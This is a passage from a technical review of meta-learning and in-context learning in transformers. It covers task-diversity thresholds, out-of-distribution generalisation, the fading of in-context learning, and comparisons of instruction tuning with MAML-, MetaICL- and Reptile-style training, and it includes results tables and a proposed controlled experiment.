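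$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. This is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

A statistician who thinks $w$ could be any draw from the normal distribution would use ridge regression instead:

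$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ lists the outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a pull toward zero, and no predictor does better on newly drawn tasks.

Suppose $D = 1$, the only training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and the new task is $w = 0.5$. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, dMMSE estimates 0.96 and ridge 0.40. After four such examples, dMMSE estimates 1.00 and ridge 0.47. More examples bring the ridge estimate closer to the true value but move the dMMSE estimate toward the training task $w = 1$.

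### A threshold in the number of tasks

The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it behaved like dMMSE, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. dMMSE also approaches ridge as the training vectors cover the space more fully, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks.

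Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the amount of training data without adding any tasks. The extra data made the model behave less like ridge regression when there were about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks ($2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$), but more like it when there were about 33,000 ($2^{15}$) or more. Even with 33,000 tasks, the model trained on about 3,900 sequences from each, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise the tasks.

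The training loss does not reward this behaviour, since above the threshold the model does slightly worse than dMMSE on its training tasks, though much better on new ones. One explanation is that the model can't store thousands of vectors precisely and so uses blurred versions of them. The researchers tested this by replacing each training vector in dMMSE with a small cloud of possible vectors, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better with about 8,000 tasks or more.

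The threshold depends on the model, the training setup and the dimension of the task vectors. A smaller model with four layers had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger model can store more tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate on new tasks. The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. This linear growth is slow compared with the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

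The threshold is far lower in a simplified model analysed in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025). In this model, the transition comes when there are as many training tasks as dimensions, so eight tasks would be enough in eight dimensions. Giving the training tasks more structure does not move the transition, whatever the test tasks are.

### Training on part of the task space

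The new tasks in the regression study came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) removed a whole region of the task space from training. Its tasks are also linear, with vectors of 10 numbers, but every vector has length 1, so it is a point on a sphere. The model trains only on the cap of points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. A 15° cap contains very similar tasks, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. Diversity here means how different the training tasks are from one another, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured it by the number of tasks.

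The researchers trained 12 models, with caps from 15° to 180°, and tested each on narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole. Models with caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it, while models with larger caps did equally well everywhere. With noise in the outputs, this transition moved to about 135°. It also occurred at about 135° in a classification version and one of two nonlinear versions, and at about 60° in the other nonlinear version.

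In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of the tasks. The model has therefore learned to handle only the remaining 6% or so without training on them, although the farthest of these tasks are about 60° from any in training. But the share of tasks covered doesn't seem to determine where the transition occurs, since it was still near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

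Models trained on much smaller caps also generalised partly to tasks outside them. An ideal Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the cap can do little better on a distant task than choose the nearest task inside the cap. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more beat this estimator near the opposite pole, although a 45° cap covers less than 1% of the sphere. Specialisation also helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on caps of up to about 90° then beat ordinary least squares on tasks from their own cap, because training had already narrowed down where the answer lay.

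Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes to see how the number and spread of tasks interact. Models trained on few tasks failed on all new tasks, even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a large cap succeeded everywhere.

Model size had no visible effect on the angle. Transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers all changed at about 120°. The experiments don't show whether training time matters, because every model trained for 58,000 steps. For a 45° cap, though, the model used only the part of each input that pointed toward the pole early in training, and later learned to use the rest.

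These results cover only one kind of novelty. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, when the form of the rule changed, or when the new task vectors were orthogonal to all the training ones. However, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), which defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces, finds both in theory and in experiments with GPT-2 that varied tasks can let a model generalise to regions that had zero probability in training.

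### Thousands of tasks from one set of images

Regression tasks share a simple formula, so a model might learn that formula without learning to learn more broadly. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) instead uses tasks made from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each task mixes all the pixels with a random matrix and shuffles the ten labels. The images no longer look like digits, and the label "3" means something different in each task, so the model has to learn from the examples in its context.

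One study found three phases as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them, and its accuracy didn't improve as it read more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced, so its accuracy rose with more examples on those tasks but not on new ones. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks and a large enough model, its accuracy also rose on new tasks, including tasks made from other image collections.

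The control was multi-task training of an ordinary network that saw one image at a time, with no accompanying examples. Larger networks could fit proportionally more tasks but never generalised to new ones.

The table shows percent accuracy on the 100th image after 99 labelled examples, for methods meta-trained on MNIST and for plain gradient descent. Random guessing gets about 10%. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothes, KMNIST has handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR-10 has photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers.

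| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| VSML, a recurrent network with shared weights | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

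The transformer beat plain gradient descent on every collection, though on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it learned very little from 99 examples. MAML did worse than plain gradient descent on MNIST itself. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML depends mainly on reusing features, which helps less when every task scrambles the pixels differently. When they gave the transformer features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%.

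More variety also made training harder. With many tasks, the loss stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps before it dropped sharply. More tasks lengthened this plateau and larger batches shortened it, so a run stopped early can look like a failure. Using one fixed label order in part of each batch removed the plateau. The model first memorised this easy case and then learned the general procedure.

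### Leaving out a whole domain of images

Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, used less artificial data than scrambled digits. Their data came from Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets in ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. They trained an image classifier on nine domains and tested it on the tenth. Each task had five classes with five labelled images each, so random guessing scores 20%. They also varied the number of training datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three datasets of the left-out domain.

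| Left-out domain | 9 training datasets | 18 training datasets | 27 training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 52.5 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| Human actions | 52.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| Remote sensing | 65.6 | 67.2 | 73.5 |
| Plants | 48.1 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| Manufacturing | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Printed and written characters | 31.0 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

More datasets helped in every domain, by between 1 and 18 points, with no sign of a sharp threshold. Braccaioli and colleagues suspect that domains such as manufacturing gained little because they depend on simple visual features. Another explanation is that the classifier gets its features from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many of the same animals. This network had sometimes already been trained on the left-out domain even though the transformer had not, much as a language model's pretraining text includes many "unseen"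 tasks.

To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images, they trained on three versions of the collection and tested on outside datasets. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 62.2% after training on about 20 classes per dataset and 88.9% after training on all the classes, with 40 images per class in both cases. Adding many more images of the same classes raised accuracy only to 90.4%. Training on ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million images, gave 79.6%. ImageNet did better on test sets that shared many of its classes.

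### When in-context learning fades

Raventós and colleagues also followed their small model through training. Below the threshold, it first moved toward ridge regression and then shifted toward dMMSE. The step at which it came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled the time. A model that can handle new tasks may therefore lose that ability if training continues.

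*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows this loss of in-context learning in a classification task. The transformer reads eight labelled handwritten characters and then labels a ninth. Three of the eight belong to the same class as the ninth, so the model can copy the label from its context. Each class also keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise the labels instead. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave the classes new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each sequence.

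Accuracy on this test rose and then fell back while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier experiment with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Accuracy also rose and then fell when the researchers replaced the characters with token embeddings from Llama language models.

Wider models kept the ability for longer, but deeper ones didn't. Models trained on more classes also kept it for longer, and for a fixed number of labelled images, more classes helped more than more images per class. A moderately skewed distribution, in which a few classes are common and most are rare, delayed both the peak and the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, unless the penalty was too strong.

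*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined what replaces in-context learning. In a two-layer transformer, the final strategy still used the context, but only as a list of possible labels. The model chose from that list the label that its weights associated with the query. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the model still gave the label from training. Similarly, MetaICL's performance barely dropped when Min and colleagues randomised the labels in its prompts.

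The two strategies share parts of the network, which may be why in-context learning appears at all. The second layer stayed nearly the same while the first layer changed its role. In-context learning persisted when the context contained the exact query image, which made copying the label as good a solution as memorising it.

In-context learning doesn't always fade. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment in which it never faded, and one with handwritten characters in which it faded only partly. The paper's theory suggests that the outcome depends on how hard each strategy is to learn. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives a similar account, in which a solution that fits the training tasks better, but takes longer to learn, slowly overtakes the one that generalises.

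Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, connect fading with the task threshold. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. A two-layer transformer trained on $K$ chains has two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the model memorises the chains and never learns to predict new ones well.
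- Between the thresholds, it learns the general method and later abandons it for memorisation. Halving the distance to the upper threshold makes the general phase last about four times as long.
- Above the upper threshold, it appears to keep the general method indefinitely, because the network can no longer store and retrieve the individual chains.

### From toy thresholds to language tasks

The largest instruction-tuning collection described earlier has 1,991 tasks, and MetaICL trained on at most 61. These counts aren't comparable with the thresholds of 8,192 and roughly 16,000 in the experiments above, because a language task isn't a random draw from a known distribution and the model has already trained on a vast range of text before meta-training begins. Being well below the thresholds therefore doesn't show that these models can only recognise tasks.

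Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold depends on the amount of data per task. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the model switched from retrieving known tasks to inferring new ones because adding tasks left less data for each one. When the data per task stayed high, the model kept retrieving. Raventós and colleagues found that extra data per task did not move the threshold. The two experiments differ in many ways, so both results may be right, but the number of tasks alone can't predict what a model will learn.

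The lack of a distance measure between language tasks is a harder problem. Goddard and colleagues could measure the angle between two regression tasks, but they note that it is less clear how to measure similarity in general. Raventós and colleagues make the related point that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks at all. For example, it is not obvious whether labelling film reviews is closer to labelling product reviews or to answering questions about films. Categories such as "classification" and "question answering" are a rough substitute for a distance, and they don't measure how much of the task space a training collection covers.

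Some of the lessons probably carry over to language models. Variety can matter more than quantity in language too, since MetaICL's direct form did better with 13 varied tasks than with 61. Random labels turn one dataset into many tasks, as Kirsch and colleagues did with digits. Symbol tuning does the same for text, and may work for the same reason. It should also protect against fading, because a model can't memorise a label that changes in every prompt. This prediction is untested on large language models, and these experiments did not test for fading either. Singh and colleagues suggest that language may postpone fading, since text has a huge number of distinct words and their distribution is very skewed.

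The regression experiments also suggest a test that needs no measure of distance, which is to train on more data from the same tasks and track scores on held-out tasks. If those scores fall while the training loss improves, the model is specializing in its training tasks and needs more varied tasks or an earlier stop. If they rise, more data on the same tasks is still useful. Braccaioli and colleagues observed both patterns in image classification. With 40 images per class, validation accuracy peaked within 200 epochs and then declined, but with many more images of the same classes it kept rising. Their result could also reflect ordinary overfitting to the images, so a test on language should vary the examples and the tasks separately.

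## Does meta-learning beat ordinary multi-task training on unseen tasks?

A language model can improve at unseen tasks without learning to learn, because training on many tasks teaches it to follow instructions and reuse skills that several tasks share. If these abilities account for most of the gain, an inner loop or examples in the prompt add little benefit for the extra computation. Instruction tuning is a good test of this explanation because its simplest version uses training prompts without examples.

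### Gains from instructions alone

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 types of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. For each type they tested, they trained a separate copy of a Google model with 137 billion weights on the other types. They also left out closely related types, so the model tested on natural language inference had not trained on paraphrase detection either. With no examples in its prompts and the best template for each dataset, the resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets and GPT-3 with examples on 10.

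This gain depended on the instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without instructions, or with only the dataset's name, the model did much worse on the task types left out of training. Instruction tuning helped models with 68 and 137 billion weights but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

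Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found no such size limit. They trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights, without four types of task: NLI, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 beat its base model on all 11 test datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine. A version with 3 billion weights also improved. Sanh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the conflict with FLAN. Their base model had first learned to fill in missing words, which they consider better preparation, and their prompts were more varied.

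The prompts, if anything, favoured GPT-3. Its score on each dataset came from a single prompt, which Sanh and colleagues believe was the best its developers had found by manual tuning, while T0's scores were medians over many prompts. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 their ten prompts for RTE, a yes/no inference dataset, it scored 58.8% with the published prompt and a median of 53.0%, close to guessing, with the other nine.

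### Instructions and examples as substitutes

Iyer and colleagues tuned Meta's OPT models on about 1,500 tasks to make OPT-IML, and tested the models with and without examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy before and after instruction tuning. The first three rows use FLAN's test datasets, with five examples for the OPT models. The last two rows use 14 standard tasks with up to 32 examples.

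| Tests and model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN's tests, FLAN's base model (137 billion weights) | 52.5 → 62.3 | 54.2 → 64.9 |
| FLAN's tests, OPT (30 billion) | 39.2 → 60.9 | 43.1 → 58.3 |
| FLAN's tests, OPT (175 billion) | 40.6 → 65.7 | 45.8 → 65.6 |
| Standard tasks, OPT (30 billion) | 59.2 → 66.3 | 60.5 → 64.4 |
| Standard tasks, OPT (175 billion) | 61.4 → 68.2 | 69.9 → 70.3 |

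On the standard tasks, examples raised the largest untuned model's score by 8.5 points and the tuned model's by only 2.1. On FLAN's tests, examples did not improve the tuned model's score. Instructions and examples therefore seem to give a model much of the same information on these benchmarks about which familiar task to do and how to answer, so a model that has learned to use instructions has less to gain from five examples.

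The gain also depends heavily on the prompts. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story, instruction tuning raised the 175-billion-weight model's score from 57.0% to 95.0% with prompts that volunteers had written. With OPT's own prompts, which came from GPT-3 and had been refined by engineers for such models, the score rose from 82.9% to 83.3%. With these prompts, the untuned model could already do most of the task. Similarly, when Sanh and colleagues deleted the instructions from another sentence-completion test, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9%.

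This matters for any claim about meta-learning that uses a raw pretrained model as its baseline. If the baseline fails mainly because it misinterprets the prompt, almost any further training will look like meta-learning.

### Examples as one ingredient of multi-task training

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-weight T5 model on more than 1,800 tasks, using a mixture of prompts with and without worked examples. They then removed one part of the training mixture at a time. The table shows accuracy without and with examples in the test prompt. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning. Neither was used in training. "Reversed tasks" are prompts that swap input and output, such as writing a review to fit a label, much as Channel MetaICL does.

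| Training mixture | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 73.8 / 74.8 |
| No prompts with examples | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 72.5 / 62.2 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 73.8 / 74.1 |

Training on prompts with examples raised the MMLU score by 13.7 points when the test prompt had examples and by 3.0 when it had none. The 3.0-point gain can't come from better use of examples, but it may come from the extra variety in the training prompts. Removing the reversed tasks from training lowered the no-example MMLU score more than removing the examples did, and reversed tasks don't need examples in the prompt.

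The second row also shows a problem with the control that earlier sections recommended, a multi-task model that gets the new task's examples at test time. Those examples can lower the model's scores if it never trained on prompts that contain examples. In that row, they lowered its MMLU score from 47.3 to 38.7. In Iyer and colleagues' tests, five examples lowered T0's average from 53.8 to 47.8, and its score on RTE from 80.2 to 47.3. A meta-trained model may therefore beat this control only because it has trained on the prompt format.

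A multi-task model that has trained on some prompts with examples is a fairer control. Longpre and colleagues found that making 5% of the training prompts this kind was enough to improve scores on prompts without examples, and that the best share was anywhere between 10% and 90%. Since this control already includes a little in-context meta-training, comparing against it shows what the rest of the recipe adds, such as putting examples in every prompt or filling a long context with them.

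When Iyer and colleagues included examples in training prompts, scores mostly fell, which doesn't fit this pattern easily. Between 7.5% and 33% of their training prompts had examples, which is within or near the range that worked for T5. Their models also overfitted to a fixed separator, and this is a more likely cause than the share of examples, since Longpre and colleagues used more varied formats.

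### When the two objectives coincide

There is also a theoretical argument that multi-task training should do about as well as some kinds of meta-learning. Wang, Zhao and Li (2021), in *Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*, consider a network whose body, with weights $\phi$, serves all $N$ tasks, while each task $i$ has its own final layer, or head, $w_i$. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on task $i$, multi-task training solves

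$$\min_{\phi,\,w_1,\ldots,w_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\phi, w_i).$$

Now take a meta-learner like ANIL, whose inner loop adapts only the head. Its objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i\big(\phi, w_i^*(\phi)\big), \qquad w_i^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{w}\,\big[\ell_i(\phi, w) + R(w)\big],$$

where $R$ stands for whatever keeps the head from fitting its examples too closely, such as a penalty or a limit on the number of steps. If we drop $R$, the inner loop finds the best head for each $\phi$, and the outer loop finds the best $\phi$ given those heads. Minimising in two stages gives the same answer as minimising over everything at once, so the two problems are identical.

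This works because the same $\ell_i$ appears in the inner and outer loops, so the meta-learner is scored on the examples it has just trained on. Wang and colleagues leave out the split between support and query examples because other researchers had found it unnecessary. With eight film reviews, though, the head that fits them best is often not the one that does best on a ninth. Meta-learning with a split trains the body to make that difference small, while the multi-task objective has no term for it.

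They also prove that the two methods make similar predictions on a new task after each fits a fresh head to the support examples. The difference is at most of order

$$\lambda\tau + \frac{1}{L} + \epsilon,$$

where $\lambda$ is the inner step size, $\tau$ the number of inner steps, $L$ the number of layers and $\epsilon$ an error that shrinks as the layers get wider. The proof assumes very wide networks with ReLU units, a squared-error loss and training in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values. The bound is tightest when $\lambda\tau$ is near zero, which means that the meta-learner's inner loop hardly moves. It is least informative about a meta-learner that adapts a lot.

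GPT-style models don't fit this setup, because all their tasks share one output layer and an inner loop usually changes weights that every task uses. In the earlier example with one shared weight and two tasks, multi-task training settled at 0.20 and full MAML at 0.80, so the equivalence can fail badly when tasks don't have their own heads.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, though they are all on images. Wang and colleagues compared a 12-layer multi-task network with MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learner that refits only its last layer. Both networks had the same structure and got a new classifier for each test task. The multi-task network did better in four of eight settings, worse in two and about the same in two. On MiniImagenet with five images per class, it scored 77.7% after 3.7 GPU hours of training, while MetaOptNet scored 78.6% after 85.6 hours. With one image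 per class, MetaOptNet led by 2.8 points, which fits the idea that the split matters most when support examples are scarce. On the larger TieredImageNet, however, the multi-task network led with both one image and five images per class.

Instruction-tuned language models show a similar benefit. Wei and colleagues tested a small form of gradient-based adaptation, training a few vectors placed before the prompt on 32 examples of tasks whose type FLAN had never trained on. FLAN often beat its base model by more than 10 points. Longpre and colleagues found that their tuned T5 model needed less fine-tuning than the original on a single new task and reached a higher final score. Multi-task training had therefore produced a better starting point for gradient descent, which is what MAML tries to do directly.

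### How unseen the test tasks are

These comparisons assume that the test tasks are new to the model, but the pretraining text may already contain some of them. Wei and colleagues checked for this overlap afterward and found no sign that it had affected their results much. Sanh and colleagues checked their pretraining text for the tasks they had left out.

Neither check can rule out that the text contained the same kind of task in another form. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which is exactly the training data one would collect for a question-answering task. A model trained on these pages has been trained on question answering, even if the pages did not include the test questions. Sanh and colleagues suspect that such material explains much of what language models can do without examples.

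When two methods start from the same base model, leaked test material helps both and tends to hide the difference between them, so contamination does not automatically favour meta-learning. It is a bigger problem when the base models differ, as in the comparisons of FLAN and T0 with GPT-3, because either side could have benefited more from the leaked material.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks are closely related. Wei and colleagues thought paraphrase detection too similar to NLI to train on before an NLI test, but T0 was trained on paraphrase questions from Quora and then tested on NLI as an unseen task. Longpre and colleagues list MMLU among their held-out tests, while Iyer and colleagues put it in the middle grade, for new datasets from a familiar category. Both descriptions are fair, since MMLU puts new exam questions in a familiar multiple-choice format. Braccaioli and colleagues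 criticize image benchmarks on similar grounds, because their domains are often alike or overlap with common training sets.

There are also few test sets, and papers often reuse the same ones. FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML all report scores on three NLI datasets: RTE, ANLI and CommitmentBank. CommitmentBank's validation set has only 56 questions, so each is worth 1.8 percentage points. On this dataset, instruction tuning lowered the largest OPT model's few-shot score from 70.0% to 53.6%. Excluding CommitmentBank raises the average gain over the 14 standard tasks from 0.4 to 1.7 points.

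The 14 gains have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.7. A method would need a lead of more than three points to stand out clearly from this noise, and most of the leads that earlier sections reported for meta-learning are smaller. With the same spread, about 40 test tasks would be enough to detect a two-point lead, but none of Min and colleagues' splits has more than 26.

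### Less to gain from a stronger model

Instruction tuning added about seven points at both OPT sizes when the prompts for the standard tasks had no examples. With examples, it added 3.9 points to the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.4 to the larger one. A large pretrained model has already learned to use the examples in its prompt, so it gains less from instruction tuning. The MetaICL results suggest the same, since GPT-J without meta-training beat the much smaller meta-trained GPT-2 in four of seven splits.

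Companies now instruction-tune nearly all their chat models before release, so a new method has to improve on models that already have broad multi-task training. Symbol tuning, which started from instruction-tuned models, helped the larger ones little on ordinary prompts but far more when the labels were arbitrary and didn't reveal the rule. Meta-training probably helps most on tasks like these, where the model can't get the answer from the instruction or its prior knowledge.

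### Comparisons on newer models

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes in-context learning as having replaced gradient-based meta-learning for quick adaptation of language models. That is a fair description of common practice, but practitioners can choose a method for its convenience as much as for its accuracy.

The experiments come closer to answering the question but don't settle it. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) reports that a meta-learning method trained on only 50 examples per task beat ordinary LoRA trained on the full datasets, by 10.3% on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and by 6.8% on one with 13 billion. But taking 50 examples from every task also balances the mixture, which could account for some of the gain. In the Flan Collection, balancing the mixture raised MMLU scores by about five points without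 any meta-learning. Training LoRA on the same 50 examples per task would separate the two effects. The method's lead over HydraLoRA, a variant of LoRA built for multi-task training, was under 1%.

In their ABMLL experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on the same task splits. The table averages results across their five test settings, two of which use the same 15 classification datasets.

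| Training | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Qwen2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 65.0 |
| Multi-task LoRA | 71.5 | 70.6 |
| MetaICL | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Reptile | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| ABMLL | 73.9 | 74.7 |
| Reptile with examples in the prompt | 75.1 | 78.4 |
| ABMLL with examples in the prompt | 77.3 | 79.6 |

On Llama 3 with no examples in the prompt, ordinary multi-task training achieves about nine tenths of ABMLL's gain. On Qwen2, it achieves less than half of MetaICL's gain. MetaICL's three-point lead over Reptile on Qwen2 comes almost entirely from paraphrase detection, where MetaICL is 13 points ahead.

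The comparison lacks a multi-task model that also gets examples in its prompt at test time. The study of long prompts by He and colleagues included one, and in-context meta-training still did better by three to nine points, but the study had no gradient-based learner. The multilingual preference study by Lin, Son and colleagues matched MAML closely with multi-task training but had no in-context learner. No study on a current model appears to have matched the training data and compute across all three methods.

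Such an experiment would be feasible for a well-equipped academic group. It would start from one open model whose pretraining text is public, so that anyone could search it for the test tasks, and train four copies on the same tasks:

- **Multi-task:** instructions only, with no examples in the prompts.
- **Mixed:** the same, but with worked examples in about a quarter of the prompts.
- **In-context:** examples in every prompt, with the loss on every answer.
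- **Gradient-based:** Reptile or first-order MAML, with some prompts that contain examples.

Each copy would get the same number of GPU hours, including the hours spent choosing its settings, which matter a good deal for MAML. Each copy would then be tested on every task under the same four conditions: with the instruction alone, with examples in the prompt, after a few gradient steps on those examples, and with both the prompt examples and the gradient steps. The step size would be chosen on separate validation tasks.

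The test would need at least 40 tasks, spread over the grades of distance, and several random seeds for each training run. Some tasks should be newer than the pretraining text, and some should have arbitrary labels so that the model can't recognise the task. If the mixed copy matched the in-context copy everywhere, most developers would need only ordinary multi-task training with a few examples included. If the gradient-based copy did better than the others only after its gradient steps, and by more on the distant tasks, the result would be hard to explain without learning to learn.
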